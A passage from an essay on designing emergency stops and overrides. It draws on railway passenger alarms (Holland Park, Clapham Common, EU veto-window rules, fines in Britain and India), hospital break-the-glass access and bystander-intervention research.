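Code-generating devices are probably the best backup for people who may call from anywhere, because the receiver can check a code without a network connection. Printed codes are a sensible reserve in case a device is lost or its battery is flat. Recognising the caller's voice can't replace either, because software can now imitate voices and a new employee may not know the caller. A switch on site has the fewest parts that can fail, but it is useless if the emergency has forced everyone to leave the building.

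Staff shortages are a reason to have a larger group of approvers. With one of three people on holiday, a two-of-three rule becomes two-of-two, and the share of emergencies stopped falls from 89.6% to 64%. A two-of-five rule with two people away still stops 89.6%. Lowering the number of required approvals whenever people fail to answer is riskier, because an attacker who can jam their phones can reduce the requirement to one. Any weaker check that takes over during an outage carries the same risk, since an attacker may be able to cause the outage.

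Sometimes no check will work, and the person who takes the call has to decide anyway, using the same threshold as someone at a button. If a missed stop would cost 10 million dollars and a needless one 2,000 dollars, a one-in-5,000 chance that the emergency is real justifies obeying the caller. If a needless stop would cost 5 million dollars, the chance has to be above one in three. When a needless stop would be that expensive, a partial stop can allow more time to decide. At the reactor, the person on duty could close only the feed valve at once, then wait for a valid code before taking any step that would ruin the batch.

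## Sending the request through a second person

The person who notices an emergency on a train is often not the best person to decide where to stop. A passenger may smell smoke that the driver can't, while the driver knows that the train is about to enter a tunnel. On many modern trains, the passenger's alarm is therefore a request that the driver can grant, postpone or refuse. British railways reached this arrangement indirectly, and at one stage gave passengers a handle that applied the brakes.

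### From cord to brake handle

The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1868*, in the Irish Statute Book, was the original British law requiring railway companies to provide "efficient means of communication" between passengers and crew on every passenger train that ran more than twenty miles without stopping. The relevant section does not mention brakes. The Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways, had to approve each method. According to *Intercommunication in Trains*, a chapter of a Victorian engineering textbook, the Board conditionally approved a cord in February 1869, shortly before the duty took effect.

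The cord worked badly. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a member of parliament asked in 1871 whether slack made the cord useless on a long train and whether women and children could work it. If each of fifteen carriages adds ten centimetres of slack, a passenger at the far end may have to pull in a metre and a half of cord before the alarm sounds. By June 1872 the minister accepted that the cord had largely failed, and the Board planned to withdraw its approval from January 1873. The companies could not agree on a replacement, so the minister gave them more time. In May 1873, Hansard records, he allowed a three-month trial of an American-style cord that ran inside the carriages, just below the roof.

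Captain Henry Tyler, who reported to the Board on the cord's failings, wanted a device that would still work after long disuse and that the driver and guards would be sure to see and hear. It had to be hard to set off by accident but "easily acted on when required". He thought electricity was the most promising method. William Preece designed an electrical system in which the passenger turned a handle. A pane of glass or paper could cover the handle to make mischievous or nervous passengers hesitate. Turning it rang bells in the guards' vans and on the engine, where a flap also dropped to show the word "STOP". The handle then stayed locked until a guard released it with a key. Engineers debated whether the driver should answer the guard by whistle or bell, but the chapter describes no answer to the passenger.

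All these devices depended on a member of the crew noticing the signal and acting on it. Continuous brakes, which work on every carriage through a shared pipe, could remove that dependence because a passenger's handle could act on the pipe directly. According to Hansard for October 1899, opinion favoured this "brake system" and most of the larger companies were taking steps to fit it. By 1933, Perez reports, the handle carried the instruction "to stop train pull handle", along with the penalty for improper use. However, a train that brakes as soon as a passenger pulls a handle may stop anywhere.

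### When stopping makes a real emergency worse

London Underground designs its alarms on the principle that staff can best deal with an emergency in a station. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch explains why in *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014). Passengers who open a door in a tunnel may step into the gap between the train and the wall and touch a live rail. On a bridge, there may be a drop outside the door and no road for a fire engine to reach the train.

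Fire is the clearest case for carrying on to the next station. If the station is 90 seconds away and leading 500 people out through a tunnel would take 40 minutes, stopping at once keeps most of them near the fire for far longer. Stopping there adds to the harm, so *L*, the harm that a stop can still prevent, is negative, and even a passenger who is certain of the fire has no good reason to do it. But if the train is dragging somebody along, stopping at once does prevent harm, because every further metre injures them.

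A stranded train can become dangerous even without a fire. In July 2019, a train carrying 500 to 600 people stopped at North Pole Junction in west London, and conditions on board deteriorated. About 30 passengers opened doors and climbed down onto the tracks while the power was still on and other trains could still pass, according to *Passengers self-detraining at North Pole Junction*. The controlled evacuation began only after more than an hour and a half, once staff had stopped the other trains and turned off the power.

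### The ten-second rule

Under the EU's rolling-stock rules (EUR-Lex, 2025), the effect of a passenger alarm depends on where the train is. If the train is standing at a platform or leaving one, the alarm applies the brakes directly, and the driver can cancel the braking only after the train has stopped completely. A train counts as leaving from the moment its doors lock until part of it has left the platform.

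Elsewhere, the alarm alerts the driver by light and sound, and the driver has 10 seconds, give or take one, to acknowledge it. If the driver does, the train keeps going and the driver chooses where to stop; otherwise, the brakes come on automatically. The driver can override this braking at any time, so even a driver who responds late can avoid stopping in a tunnel. BSI's *Railway applications passenger alarm system*, the standard for such alarms on main lines, describes the aim as letting the driver keep the train moving or stop it "at a safe location".

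Having no delay at platforms makes sense because passengers may get caught in the doors there. A train accelerating at one metre per second squared travels 50 metres in ten seconds and could kill somebody whose coat is trapped. A needless stop also does the least harm at a platform.

Passengers can't cancel an alarm once they have raised it. The driver's acknowledgement silences the sound in the cab and must be perceptible where the passenger raised the alarm. If staff have isolated the alarm system or it has broken down, pulling the alarm must apply the brakes directly, because the driver may not receive the message.

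London's Underground trains also brake directly if any part of the train is at a platform, but between stations they continue automatically to the next platform. That is a reasonable default for a train that can drive itself. On a train that needs a driver, ten seconds of silence may mean that the driver has collapsed, which is a reason to stop regardless of what the passenger wanted. Perez found a similar rule in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. If a train set off a detonator, a small warning charge on the rail, the driver had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

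### Holland Park, 2013

On 25 August 2013 smoke from a faulty motor entered a busy Central line train at Holland Park station. As the train pulled out, a passenger in the fifth car raised the alarm. The brakes stopped the train after about five metres. Its doors stayed locked, although only part of the first car was in the tunnel and the rest of the train was beside the platform.

The driver asked passengers in one car over the alarm's intercom what was wrong. They shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they were shouting about a fight. On his screen he saw a man on the platform pulling at the doors and thought he was trying to join the fight. The driver called the line controller 47 seconds after the train stopped, then went to investigate without his portable radio. The controllers soon saw on camera that passengers were climbing out, and repeatedly tried to reach the driver.

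The first passenger climbed out about 100 seconds after the train stopped. The driver opened the doors nearly four minutes after the stop, and by then around 13 people, including children, had got out through the gaps between the cars. RAIB's account and camera images show them reaching the platform, although Perez writes that they climbed onto the track. Nobody reported an injury, and there had been almost no risk from fire. Climbing out was more dangerous, because someone could have fallen between the cars onto the track.

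RAIB found that fear spread because passengers perceived little or no response to their alarms, could not open the doors and saw no staff. One passenger wondered whether the driver was incapacitated. The driver had answered within moments, but only one car at a time could hear him on the intercom, and he wrongly believed he had spoken to the whole train. When a driver acknowledges an alarm, the words "driver aware" light up below that alarm's handle, where someone at the other end of a crowded car is unlikely to see them.

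Perez concludes that the stop worked as designed and that the arrangements around it failed. That holds for the brakes, but the alarm was also the passengers' line to the driver, and its design contributed to the confusion. Passengers raised seven alarms in just under three minutes. Each alarm from a new car sounded at full volume again, which the driver mistook for a single alarm timing out. Pressing the intercom button cut off any conversation in progress and connected him to the last car that had called, without showing him which car it was. In 20 years on the line he had never dealt with several alarms at once, and his refresher training had not covered it.

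RAIB recommended a review of the alarm's design. *Recommendation(s) Status* lists that recommendation as implemented because London Underground carried out the review. The company proposed no further action.

### Clapham Common, 2023

Almost the same thing happened on a larger scale on the Northern line on 5 May 2023. A passenger raised the alarm as a smoky train left Clapham Common, and the train stopped with two of its six cars in the tunnel. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common London Underground* (2024) estimates that about 100 of the 500 passengers got out by themselves, some between the cars and others through windows that people had broken. A few reported minor injuries. The platform is only 3.7 metres wide, with a track on each side, and passengers were less likely to fall onto the far track only because another train happened to be standing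 there.

The driver called the controller, who was busy with another incident. The driver also asked the passengers what was wrong but could not make out the answer. Guessing that the smell was a routine problem caused by heat and dust from the brakes, the driver kept trying to reach the control room. Nobody made an announcement to the train for about four and a half minutes. London Underground's rule book required drivers to inform the controller first and the passengers second, but had no instructions for when the controller didn't answer.

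A second request went unanswered on the platform. The driver could not open the rear doors without also opening some in the tunnel, but a station assistant could open them one set at a time from outside. The rule book let staff do this in an emergency without permission. The assistant did not know that, and at 17:44:59 radioed the station manager to ask. The manager was closing the station gates in heavy noise and heard at most part of the message. Passengers began climbing out nine seconds after the request, and somebody broke the first window about 20 seconds later. The assistant called three more times. At 17:47:20, two minutes and 21 seconds after the first call, the control room told the assistant to open the doors.

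If the assistant had been following a rule to ask, and then open the doors if nobody refused within 15 seconds, the first doors could have opened at about 17:45:14, before anyone broke a window. But the rule would have helped only if staff had learned it, and the existing emergency rule would have been faster still. London Underground had added a Holland Park exercise to its drivers' refresher training, then dropped it in 2016 when it cut that training from four days a year to one. Neither the driver nor the assistant at Clapham Common had heard of the earlier incident.

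RAIB made three recommendations, on staff procedures, retaining lessons from past incidents, and risk assessment. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2025), a letter from the railway regulator, lists only the recommendation on past lessons as closed. The one on staff procedures, which covers how staff communicate with passengers, was still open almost two years after the incident.

### The veto window

The EU rule is an example of a more general design. A veto window is a fixed time in which a second person may cancel a requested stop before it takes effect by itself. The system should tell the requester at once that it has received the request, without waiting for the second person to answer. What happens next depends on that person:

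| Second person | Machine | Message to everyone affected |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms | Stops at once | The machine is stopping, and what to do next |
| Vetoes | Keeps running | Why, and when or where it will stop |
| Does not answer in time | Stops by itself | Nobody has answered, so the machine is stopping |

The message has to reach everyone affected, because people who can't see the requester's indicator will act on what they can see, which at Holland Park and Clapham Common was smoke and locked doors.

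A veto window gives a different result from two-person approval only when the second person doesn't answer in time. Suppose that person answers 80% of requests in time and judges 95% of those correctly. If a stop needs approval, 76% of real emergencies lead to a stop and 4% of misuse succeeds. With a veto window, 96% of real emergencies lead to a stop and 24% of misuse succeeds. Both figures are 20 percentage points higher because 20% of requests go unanswered in time.

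The better default therefore depends on the ratio of emergencies × *L* to misuse attempts × *S*, not on how reliable the second person is. If the ratio is above 1, silence from the second person should lead to a stop. At the hypothetical site from earlier, the two defaults perform equally well with the harsher stop, and the veto window performs much better with the gentler one.

This assumes that silence is equally likely in an emergency and in a prank, and that waiting does no harm, neither of which is exactly true. An emergency may disable the second person, which strengthens the case for stopping by default, but a saboteur can wait until that person is away, which weakens it. The window also has to be short compared with the time the harm takes to unfold. If pausing is safe and causes little disruption, the machine can pause during the window and resume after a veto. An AI agent could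 hold back its next action, but a train that pauses in a tunnel creates the problem the window is meant to avoid.

Ten seconds gives a driver time to press a button but not to find out what is wrong. At Holland Park, the driver still misunderstood the problem after 47 seconds. Under the EU rule, acknowledging the alarm ends the countdown, and no second deadline follows. If a driver presses the button by reflex and then gets distracted, the passengers see a lit sign while the train keeps moving. A designer can separate acknowledging the alarm from deciding not to stop, and give the decision its own, longer deadline. If an automatic stop would be dangerous when that deadline passes, the system can pass the request to somebody else. On urban railways, this could be the control centre. The standard described in iTeh Standards' *Railway applications* already allows passengers' calls to go there.

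### An absent, overloaded or hostile second person

Stopping by default makes up for an absent second person only if the requester needs a stop. At Holland Park, the train had already stopped when the driver left his cab. The passengers wanted the doors open, but they had no control to open them and no default that would do it. EU rules require main-line trains to have emergency door releases that passengers can work at low speed. London Underground omits these releases because its tunnels have live rails, and the passengers who climbed down at North Pole Junction show that the danger is real. It is safer to keep the second person within reach, for example by having drivers carry their radios when they leave the cab, as RAIB recommended.

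Overload is harder to solve, because a real emergency produces many requests at once. While the Holland Park driver was talking to passengers and the controller, five more alarms interrupted him. The EU rules reduce this burden by making the driver's first acknowledgement count for all later alarms until the crew have reset them. But if one passenger reports a smell in the first car and another then reports a heart attack in the eighth, the second passenger sees an acknowledgement that the driver never gave. The system could automatically light a sign to show it has received the later alarm, and use "driver aware" only for alarms the driver has looked at.

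Where one person supervises many machines, an attacker can deliberately overload that person with requests. If each request takes 30 seconds to check and the window is two minutes, the supervisor can check four of ten simultaneous requests, and the other six machines stop by default. Jamming the supervisor's phone would stop all ten. These stops may be tolerable if the machines restart easily. If a stop is dangerous, as at the chemical reactor, the default should be a limited step such as closing the feed valve. Limiting the number of requests per account would also help, provided the limit doesn't block someone reporting several real faults.

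A hostile second person can veto a stop that everyone else needs. The Germanwings cockpit door also gave the person inside time to veto an emergency entry request, and the co-pilot held that power. Such cases are rare, but they may be among the worst emergencies because the person with the veto caused them.

Requiring two people to agree on a veto makes it harder to block a real emergency request, but it also lets more misuse through. If each person still responds 80% of the time and judges correctly 95% of the time, independently of the other, wrongful vetoes of real emergencies fall from 4% to about 0.2%, while successful misuse rises from 24% to 42%. A designer could instead let each supervisor veto only once, so that a repeated request from somebody else goes to a different supervisor. A designer can also remove the veto wherever stopping is nearly always safe, as the EU rules do for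 trains at platforms.

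## Penalising and reviewing misuse

When a stop takes effect without anyone's approval, as a passenger alarm does at a platform, the operator can respond to misuse only afterwards, by punishing the person or by finding out what happened and changing something. Railways have relied mainly on punishment since 1868, and figures from Britain and India give a rough idea of what it achieves.

### Britain's fine

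The 1868 Act that required railway companies to provide a passenger alarm also penalised its misuse. According to the Irish Statute Book, a passenger who used the alarm "without reasonable and sufficient cause" risked a penalty of up to £5, while a company that failed to provide one risked only £10.

The £5 warning was still in place seventy years later. The Evening Post's *Queer "Emergencies"* (1938), a short item in a New Zealand newspaper, reports that about 200 passengers a year pulled the cord to stop British trains, most for genuine distress such as sudden illness. The most common offenders had boarded the wrong train or missed their station. One woman stopped a train to retrieve her false teeth, which had fallen out of the window.

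The annotated text of the 1868 clause shows that a 1977 Act doubled the fine on British Rail from £25 to £50, and that the clause lapsed in Great Britain in 1997. The Strategic Rail Authority's *Railway Byelaws* (2005) now set the maximum at "level 3", which is £1,000. Relative to pay, that is close to the pre-war penalty of £5, which in 1938 was about a week and a half's wages for a male manual worker. The current £1,000 is a little over a week's pay for a typical full-time employee.

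Holden (2019), in *Warning from Greater Anglia about emergency cord pulling*, reports that passengers on one company's trains in eastern England maliciously activated the emergency alarm 219 times in 2018. This caused more than 4,000 minutes of delay, or about 18 minutes per activation. The delay is partly due to the design. The alarm on those trains applies the brakes at once, and the driver can't override it and has to walk back through the train to find the handle and reset it.

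If the 1938 figure is right, passengers then pulled the cord about once in every 6 million journeys, for any reason. Greater Anglia carried more than 80 million passengers a year, and its malicious activations alone came to roughly one in 400,000 journeys. The comparison is rough, because the newspaper gave no source and Greater Anglia may count activations by people who overslept as malicious. Still, the fine was worth about the same in both periods, so it can't explain much of the difference. Easier detection may explain some of it, because many pre-war carriages had small closed compartments where a guard could soon work out who had pulled the cord.

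### India's minimum sentences

Section 141 of India's Railways Act of 1989 uses the same test as the British Act of 1868, "reasonable and sufficient cause". According to India Code, the government's collection of statutes, the penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 1,000 rupees, or both. For misusing the alarm chain, a court must impose a fine of at least 500 rupees for a first offence and at least three months in prison for a later one, unless it records special reasons for leniency.

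In June 2026 India moved many minor railway offences out of the criminal courts. The Sentinel reports that railway police can now collect penalties for them on the spot. Section 141 did not change, so alarm cases still go to court. Section 141's maximum fine now looks low beside the new penalties. A passenger who refuses to leave someone else's reserved berth owes 2,000 rupees, twice the maximum fine for stopping the train, although only stopping the train can lead to prison.

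The numbers are far larger in India than in Britain. Free Press Journal's *Central Railway Registers Over 11,000 Cases Of Alarm Chain Misuse* reports 11,434 cases on one railway zone between April 2023 and June 2024. The railway prosecuted 9,657 people and collected 63.21 lakh rupees (6.3 million), or about 655 rupees a person.

Later reports cover smaller areas. *722 Alarm Chain-Pulling Incidents Reported In Bhusawal Division In Four Months* (Sajgure, 2026) and *539 Chain Pulling Cases in 4 Months* (Singh, 2025) each cover one division of Central Railway. *Railway cracks down on unwarranted alarm chain pulling; over 1K cases registered* (Babushahi, 2026) covers Ferozepur in Punjab, and *RPF registers 196 cases for unlawful alarm chain* (The Morung Express, 2025) covers the Northeast Frontier Railway. The table converts their totals to comparable rates. "People caught" means people who were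 arrested, prosecuted or penalised, depending on the report.

| Area | Period | Cases a month | People caught per 100 cases | Rupees collected per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Railway, all divisions | Apr 2023 – Jun 2024 | 762 | 84 | 655 |
| Bhusawal division | Apr 2023 – Jun 2024 | 195 | 96 | 771 |
| Bhusawal division | Apr – Jul 2026 | 181 | 93 | 351 |
| Pune division | Apr 2023 – Jun 2024 | 133 | 72 | 537 |
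| Pune division | Jan – Apr 2025 | 135 | 62 | 612 |
| Ferozepur division | Jul 2025 – Jan 2026 | 145 | 90 | 106 |
| Northeast Frontier Railway | 2024 | 175 | 100 | 396 |

Three of the averages are below the 500-rupee minimum, possibly because many cases were still awaiting judgment or because the courts often found special reasons for leniency. Ferozepur's average remained low in the first five months of 2026, when courts imposed 84,300 rupees in fines in 630 cases, according to Babushahi's *RPF cracks down on unnecessary chain pulling* (2026). None of these reports mentions anyone going to prison for three months for a second offence.

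### Disabling the alarm

*Removal of Alarm Chain Apparatus* (Lok Sabha, 1955) records a September 1955 exchange in the lower house of India's parliament, in which a member asked why some trains no longer had alarm chains. The government answered that the North-Eastern Railway had "blanked off" the chains on six trains because passengers misused them so often. The member objected that this punished everyone on the train instead of the offenders. Another member asked whether chain-pulling had fallen since, and a colleague pointed out that passengers on those trains no longer had chains to pull.

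The practice continued, and Lok Sabha's *Alarm Chains on North-Eastern Railway* (1961) records a debate about it after a well-known journalist, Rama Rao, died. One member said nobody could stop Rao's train for thirty miles. The Speaker thought a working chain might have saved him.

Chain pulls on that railway rose from 5,227 in 1957 to 13,867 in 1960, far faster than passenger numbers could have grown, and the deputy minister estimated that at least 95% were unjustified in each of the first three years. Robbers also used the chain to stop a train and escape. The railways minister said the railway disabled chains only on the worst sections and for limited periods, and that crime had not risen there.

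However, alarms are also for emergencies other than crime, such as falls, fires and heart attacks. In the yearly sum used earlier to compare barriers, a disabled alarm misses every emergency. Disabling alarms could still do the least harm overall if needless stops did enough damage, but the government could not have known that without counting the emergencies. The Speaker asked how many of the unjustified pulls were part of a robbery and how many were boys fooling about, and the deputy minister had no figures for that either.

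### The reasons people give

A railway that knows why people pull the alarm chain can often respond more usefully than by fining them. Prokerala's *Unauthorised alarm chain pulling delays 86 trains on Eastern Railway in May* (2026) lists the reasons recorded in one month of police logs. It accounts for 46 pulls, excluding six unidentified people and one military case.

| Reason | Pulls | Could a non-emergency help channel remove it? |
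|---|---|---|
| Pulled the chain by accident, or hung luggage on it | 12 | No. The handle needs a better design or position |
| Wanted to get off near a home village | 8 | No. The passenger wants the stop itself |
| Overslept, or boarded the wrong train | 11 | Some, if staff can arrange a free trip back |
| Failed to board or get off in time, or had a relative who did | 12 | Some, if station staff can look after the person left behind |
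| Dropped a phone, or left luggage on the platform | 3 | Most, if staff can recover the property |

A help channel might therefore remove up to 26 of the 46, or 57%. The real figure is probably much lower, because India already has such a channel. Central Railway told passengers in 2024 to call the 139 helpline or find a ticket examiner in a non-emergency, and Northern Railway gave the same advice in May 2026, according to The Patriot's *Over 5,100 people held for misuse of alarm chain in Delhi Divison* (2026). The helpline can't help a passenger who wakes up as their station passes, because they have only a minute or two to act and a call won't stop the train.

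The channel has to offer something nearly as good as stopping. In October 2025 a passenger on the Mangala Express pulled the chain and climbed down to fetch a phone that had fallen out of the window, according to Konkan Railway's *Case Registered for Misuse of Alarm Chain Pulling on Mangala Express*. Stopping the train would have been less tempting if the passenger could have reported the spot and expected track staff to return the phone that evening. If the likely reply was a form to fill in, pulling the chain was the better way to get the phone back.

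These reasons come from people caught by the police, so some may be excuses. An accident is an obvious excuse, though it may not help much, since railway authorities in Bhusawal treat even accidental pulls as violations. A fine can persuade people not to hang bags on the chain, but it can't stop someone from knocking it in a crowded carriage. Pune's railway took a more promising approach and modified some coaches to prevent accidental pulls.

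### Do penalties work?

The average cost of an offence to the offender is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting it. If the railway catches 1% of offenders, raising the fine from 250 rupees to 2,500 raises the average cost of a pull from 2.5 rupees to 25. A fine of 50 rupees would have the same average cost if the railway caught half of them.

Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much stronger evidence that likely arrest deters crime than that longer prison sentences do. A fine for stopping a train is very different from a prison sentence, but the North-Eastern Railway's experience fits this pattern. Parliament had raised the fine from 50 rupees to 250 by 1961, and the deputy minister admitted that it made little difference because guards could not catch anyone. They could see which carriage the alarm came from, but nobody inside would say who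 had pulled the chain. The government had no count of people punished. A member of Parliament added that the notices in most trains still gave the old fine, so many passengers could not have known about the increase.

Members suggested fining everyone in the carriage, but the Speaker replied that nobody would then travel by train. The government already offered a 50-rupee reward to anyone who helped catch an offender, which gave witnesses a reason to speak up. Greater Anglia asks witnesses to text the police, which is a cheaper way to get the same information.

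India's railways now catch far more people, and figures from the Bhusawal division offer a rough test of whether larger fines deter misuse. Between 2023–24 and mid-2026, the amount collected per person fell by more than half, while the share of offenders caught stayed above 90%. Misuse should have risen if the size of the fine mattered much, but cases fell slightly, from 195 a month to 181. However, the two periods cover different seasons, unpaid or undecided fines may account for some of the fall in the amount collected, and passengers probably did not know what the average offender paid. The figures are also discouraging about how well a high chance of being caught deters misuse, since the division still had about 180 cases a month while catching nine in ten offenders.

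Cases in Pune fell by a third, from 181 in November 2024 to 120 in March 2025, and the railway credited patrols, ticket checks, publicity and coach modifications. Fines were only one part of that campaign, so the fall can't be attributed to them alone. Some improvement was also likely anyway, because November was unusually bad compared with the 2023–24 average of 133 cases a month. The monthly average for January to April 2025 was 135, slightly above the 2023–24 average. April 2025 had 14% fewer cases than April 2024, which is more encouraging but compares only two months.

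Arrest counts are worse evidence of misuse than counts of chain pulls because they rise when police step up enforcement. Eastern Railway's *Crime Figure of Railway Act 1989 in Different Section* (2025) shows 1,074 arrests in 2024 and 854 in the first seven months of 2025, an increase from about 90 a month to 122. The average fine was 612 rupees in both periods. In May 2026 the same railway made 58 arrests. Delhi's arrests fell from 432 a month in 2025 to 371 a month in early 2026. Either fall could reflect better behaviour or fewer patrols. East Central Railway detained 1,175 people during one month-long drive, according to News Station's *1,175 Held for Chain Pulling, 3,061 Men Caught in Women's Coaches*, but that total does not show a surge in misuse.

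Some railways say that penalties deter misuse without measuring the effect. In December 2025, police waited near a signal in Goa where passengers pulled the alarm chain to get off between stations, and caught 31 people. A court fined the leader 1,100 rupees and the others 600 each for several offences. Konkan Railway's *Passengers Apprehended for Unauthorised Alarm Chain Pulling on Train No. 12742* says the check had a deterrent effect but doesn't give the number of chain pulls there before or after it.

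A modest fine can even make misuse more acceptable. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six introduced a small fine, and late collections there roughly doubled, then stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents had apparently come to see the fine as the price of a service. A passenger who would otherwise spend hours getting back to a village might see a 500-rupee fine for stopping the train the same way, although a 15-minute halt delays a thousand people by a total of 250 hours.

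No controlled test of fines for misusing passenger alarms seems to exist. A railway could cheaply run a controlled test of patrols, which would at least show whether a greater certainty of being caught deters misuse. Pune put police escorts on 24 vulnerable routes. If it had randomly chosen 12 of them to get escorts first, it could have used its ordinary records to find out whether escorts reduce alarm pulls, even if passenger numbers changed. An owner of many buildings can test alarm covers the same way.

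### What a fine does to a genuine user

There also seems to be no direct evidence on whether fines deter people in a real emergency, because railways count pulls but don't record passengers who held back because of the warning. The British report from 1938 suggests that a prominent £5 warning did not deter everyone, since most of the people who pulled the cord had good reason to. The Speaker of India's lower house also told the 1961 debate that he had pulled the chain himself one night when a stranger clung to the outside of his compartment and asked to come in.

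The worry is still reasonable because the person at the alarm pays the fine, while someone else usually benefits. For example, a passer-by might be willing to give up 1,000 dollars to save a stranger and expect a 10% chance of a 1,000-dollar fine if the emergency turns out not to be real. A needless stop would cost them 100 dollars on average, so by the earlier threshold rule, pressing the alarm is worthwhile for them only when the chance of an emergency exceeds 100 / 1,100, or about 9%. The right threshold in the first example of that rule was 0.5%. If a credible good-faith defence cuts the expected chance of a fine to 1%, the passer-by's threshold drops to about 1%.

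In this example, the size of the fine matters less than whether the passer-by trusts the authorities to recognise an honest mistake. A designer can keep a heavy penalty for hoaxes if the rule and the sign make the exception clear. "Penalty for improper use" leaves a worried passenger to guess what counts as improper. A sign could say that nobody will be fined for an honest mistake.

### Breaking the glass in hospitals

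Hospitals face the same trade-off with patients' records. A system that lets every employee open every record makes snooping easy, but a strict one may lock out a doctor whose unconscious patient normally attends a different department. Many hospitals therefore add a "break-the-glass" override. A doctor without permission sees a warning, gives a reason and gets the record immediately. The system logs the access for later review. American health-privacy rules require hospitals to have a procedure for emergency access and a way to record activity in their systems.

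Review is practical only if overrides are rare. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), Røstad and Edsberg examined a Norwegian hospital system that relied heavily on overrides. In one month, staff used them about 295,000 times. About 43% of users did so, and the overrides involved the records of 54% of about 99,000 patients. They concluded that this was far too common to count as an exception. Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was very large and many of the recorded reasons came from a preset list or explained nothing.

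At two minutes per entry, checking one month's log would take almost 10,000 hours, the full-time work of about 60 people. A random 1% sample would take around 100 hours, but someone who snooped once would have only a 1% chance of having that entry checked. Reviewers can catch more misuse by starting with entries that look suspicious, such as staff opening the records of colleagues, neighbours or people in the news.

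The log still helped show why staff needed the override. The more informative reasons described routine work that the normal permissions should have covered. Fixing those permissions would leave fewer entries to review and make real misuse easier to spot. It would also keep the warning meaningful, since people soon stop reading a warning they click through several times a day.

Prompt detection can work well even when the response is very mild. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (2022), studied 444 employees of an American medical centre whom software had caught viewing records without authorisation. The centre emailed a warning to 219 of them, and only four (2%) did it again. Of the 225 who got no email, 90 (40%) did. This is much better evidence than any of the railway figures,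 because it has a comparison group. However, it comes from a single hospital, and Culbertson ran a company that sells such monitoring software. The employees also had jobs to lose and were easy to identify, whereas a passenger who disappears into the crowd can't be sent a warning.

### Protecting honest mistakes

A good-faith defence protects people who reasonably believed there was an emergency, even if they were wrong. It should depend on what the person could see and know at the time. A rule that punished every needless stop would mostly punish the people a designer wants to encourage, since most stops can be needless even when everybody acts correctly.

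British law unevenly protects people who act on an honest mistake. The byelaw on alarms applies only to people who act without reasonable cause, but the one on escalators allows passengers to press the marked stop button only "in an emergency". Under a literal reading, a person who wrongly thinks that a scarf has caught in the steps breaks the escalator rule. Another byelaw uses the same wording about stopping a train, so pulling the handle by mistake might be lawful under the alarm byelaw but an offence under this one. A court may well excuse an honest mistake, but a person deciding whether to press can't be sure it will. India's wording has a different weakness, because a court may find even a reasonable cause insufficient. Central Railway reduces the doubt by publishing examples of valid reasons, namely fire, illness, crime and accidents while boarding or getting off.

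Good records make the defence usable. The log should show the time and place, the state of the machine and, where possible, who triggered the stop and their account in their own words. Staff should take that account afterwards, because asking for it first would delay the stop. A camera image or sensor reading from the minute before is particularly valuable because it can confirm that there was smoke or that a child had disappeared from view. The same record makes it harder for a prankster to invent a story.

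The reviewer can then send accidental stops to the people who design the control, and honest mistakes to the people who write the signs and train the staff. Only cases with evidence of deliberate misuse need to go to the people who impose penalties. In doubtful cases the operator should have to prove misuse, because a frightened passenger will rarely have evidence of what they saw.

American aviation goes further and rewards people for reporting their own mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. An operator could offer similar terms to staff who trigger an emergency stop by mistake and report it the same day. The reviewer would get an honest explanation while the details are fresh, and staff would have less reason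 to hide their involvement.

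## Finding out whether people will use the override

Railway records don't show why passengers hold back, so a designer has to break people's response into steps. The social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley argued that bystanders help only if they notice an event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility, know what to do and do it. To use an override, a person similarly has to notice the danger, interpret it correctly, feel entitled to stop the system, find the control and operate it.

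Improving the weakest step helps most. If people walk past the button because they mistake the smoke for steam, a brighter button will help little. Suppose 90% of people get through each of four steps, but only 30% get through the fifth. About 20% would then stop the system. Making one of the strong steps perfect would raise that to 22%, while bringing the weak step up to 90% would raise it to 59%.

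### Noticing the danger and interpreting it

In an experiment published in 1968, Latané and Darley asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let white smoke in through a vent. According to a textbook chapter from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, people working alone noticed the smoke after about 5 seconds, but in groups of three nobody noticed it for more than 20 seconds. Within four minutes, 75% of the people working alone had reported it, but only one of the eight groups had. Two more groups reported it later, and the other five never did, even after smoke had filled the room.

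Slow noticing explains little of this gap, since 15 seconds is short compared with four minutes. The groups failed mostly because people misinterpreted the smoke. Each person saw the others sitting calmly and concluded that nothing was wrong, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Latané and Darley also seated single participants with two actors who ignored the smoke, and only one participant in ten reported it.

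If three people each reported smoke 75% of the time regardless of the others, at least one would report it in 98% of groups. The actual figure was 38%. With only eight groups, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%, but even 76% is far below 98%. A designer can counter this drop in reporting by giving people better evidence of danger than one another's reactions, such as a spoken announcement set off by a smoke sensor.

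Experts misread emergencies too. At 2:51 a.m. on 15 November 2014, alarms at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, started signaling high pressure. Perez quotes the US Chemical Safety Board's finding that the operators blamed condensate (mostly water) collecting in the vent pipes, a common, long-standing problem. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, which is highly toxic. Draining the pipes, the usual remedy for condensate, released the chemical and killed four workers.

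The operators had noticed the alarms and had the training and authority to respond, but they misinterpreted them because the same alarm had so often meant something harmless. Suppose water had caused 199 of every 200 such alarms. An operator who assumed water would be right 99.5% of the time, yet with the losses used earlier (10 million dollars for a missed stop and 50,000 for a needless one), the 0.5% chance of being wrong would be enough to justify a stop. Telling operators to be more careful is a weak remedy. A gas detector that distinguishes the chemical from water would help more, and so would fixing the condensate problem that had led them to discount the alarm.

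Sometimes people get no sign that they need to use an override. Perez mentions a 2004 explosion at a Glasgow factory, where a corroded underground pipe leaked gas into a basement that had no gas detector. The staff there would not have used an emergency stop, however well they had practised.

### Feeling entitled to act

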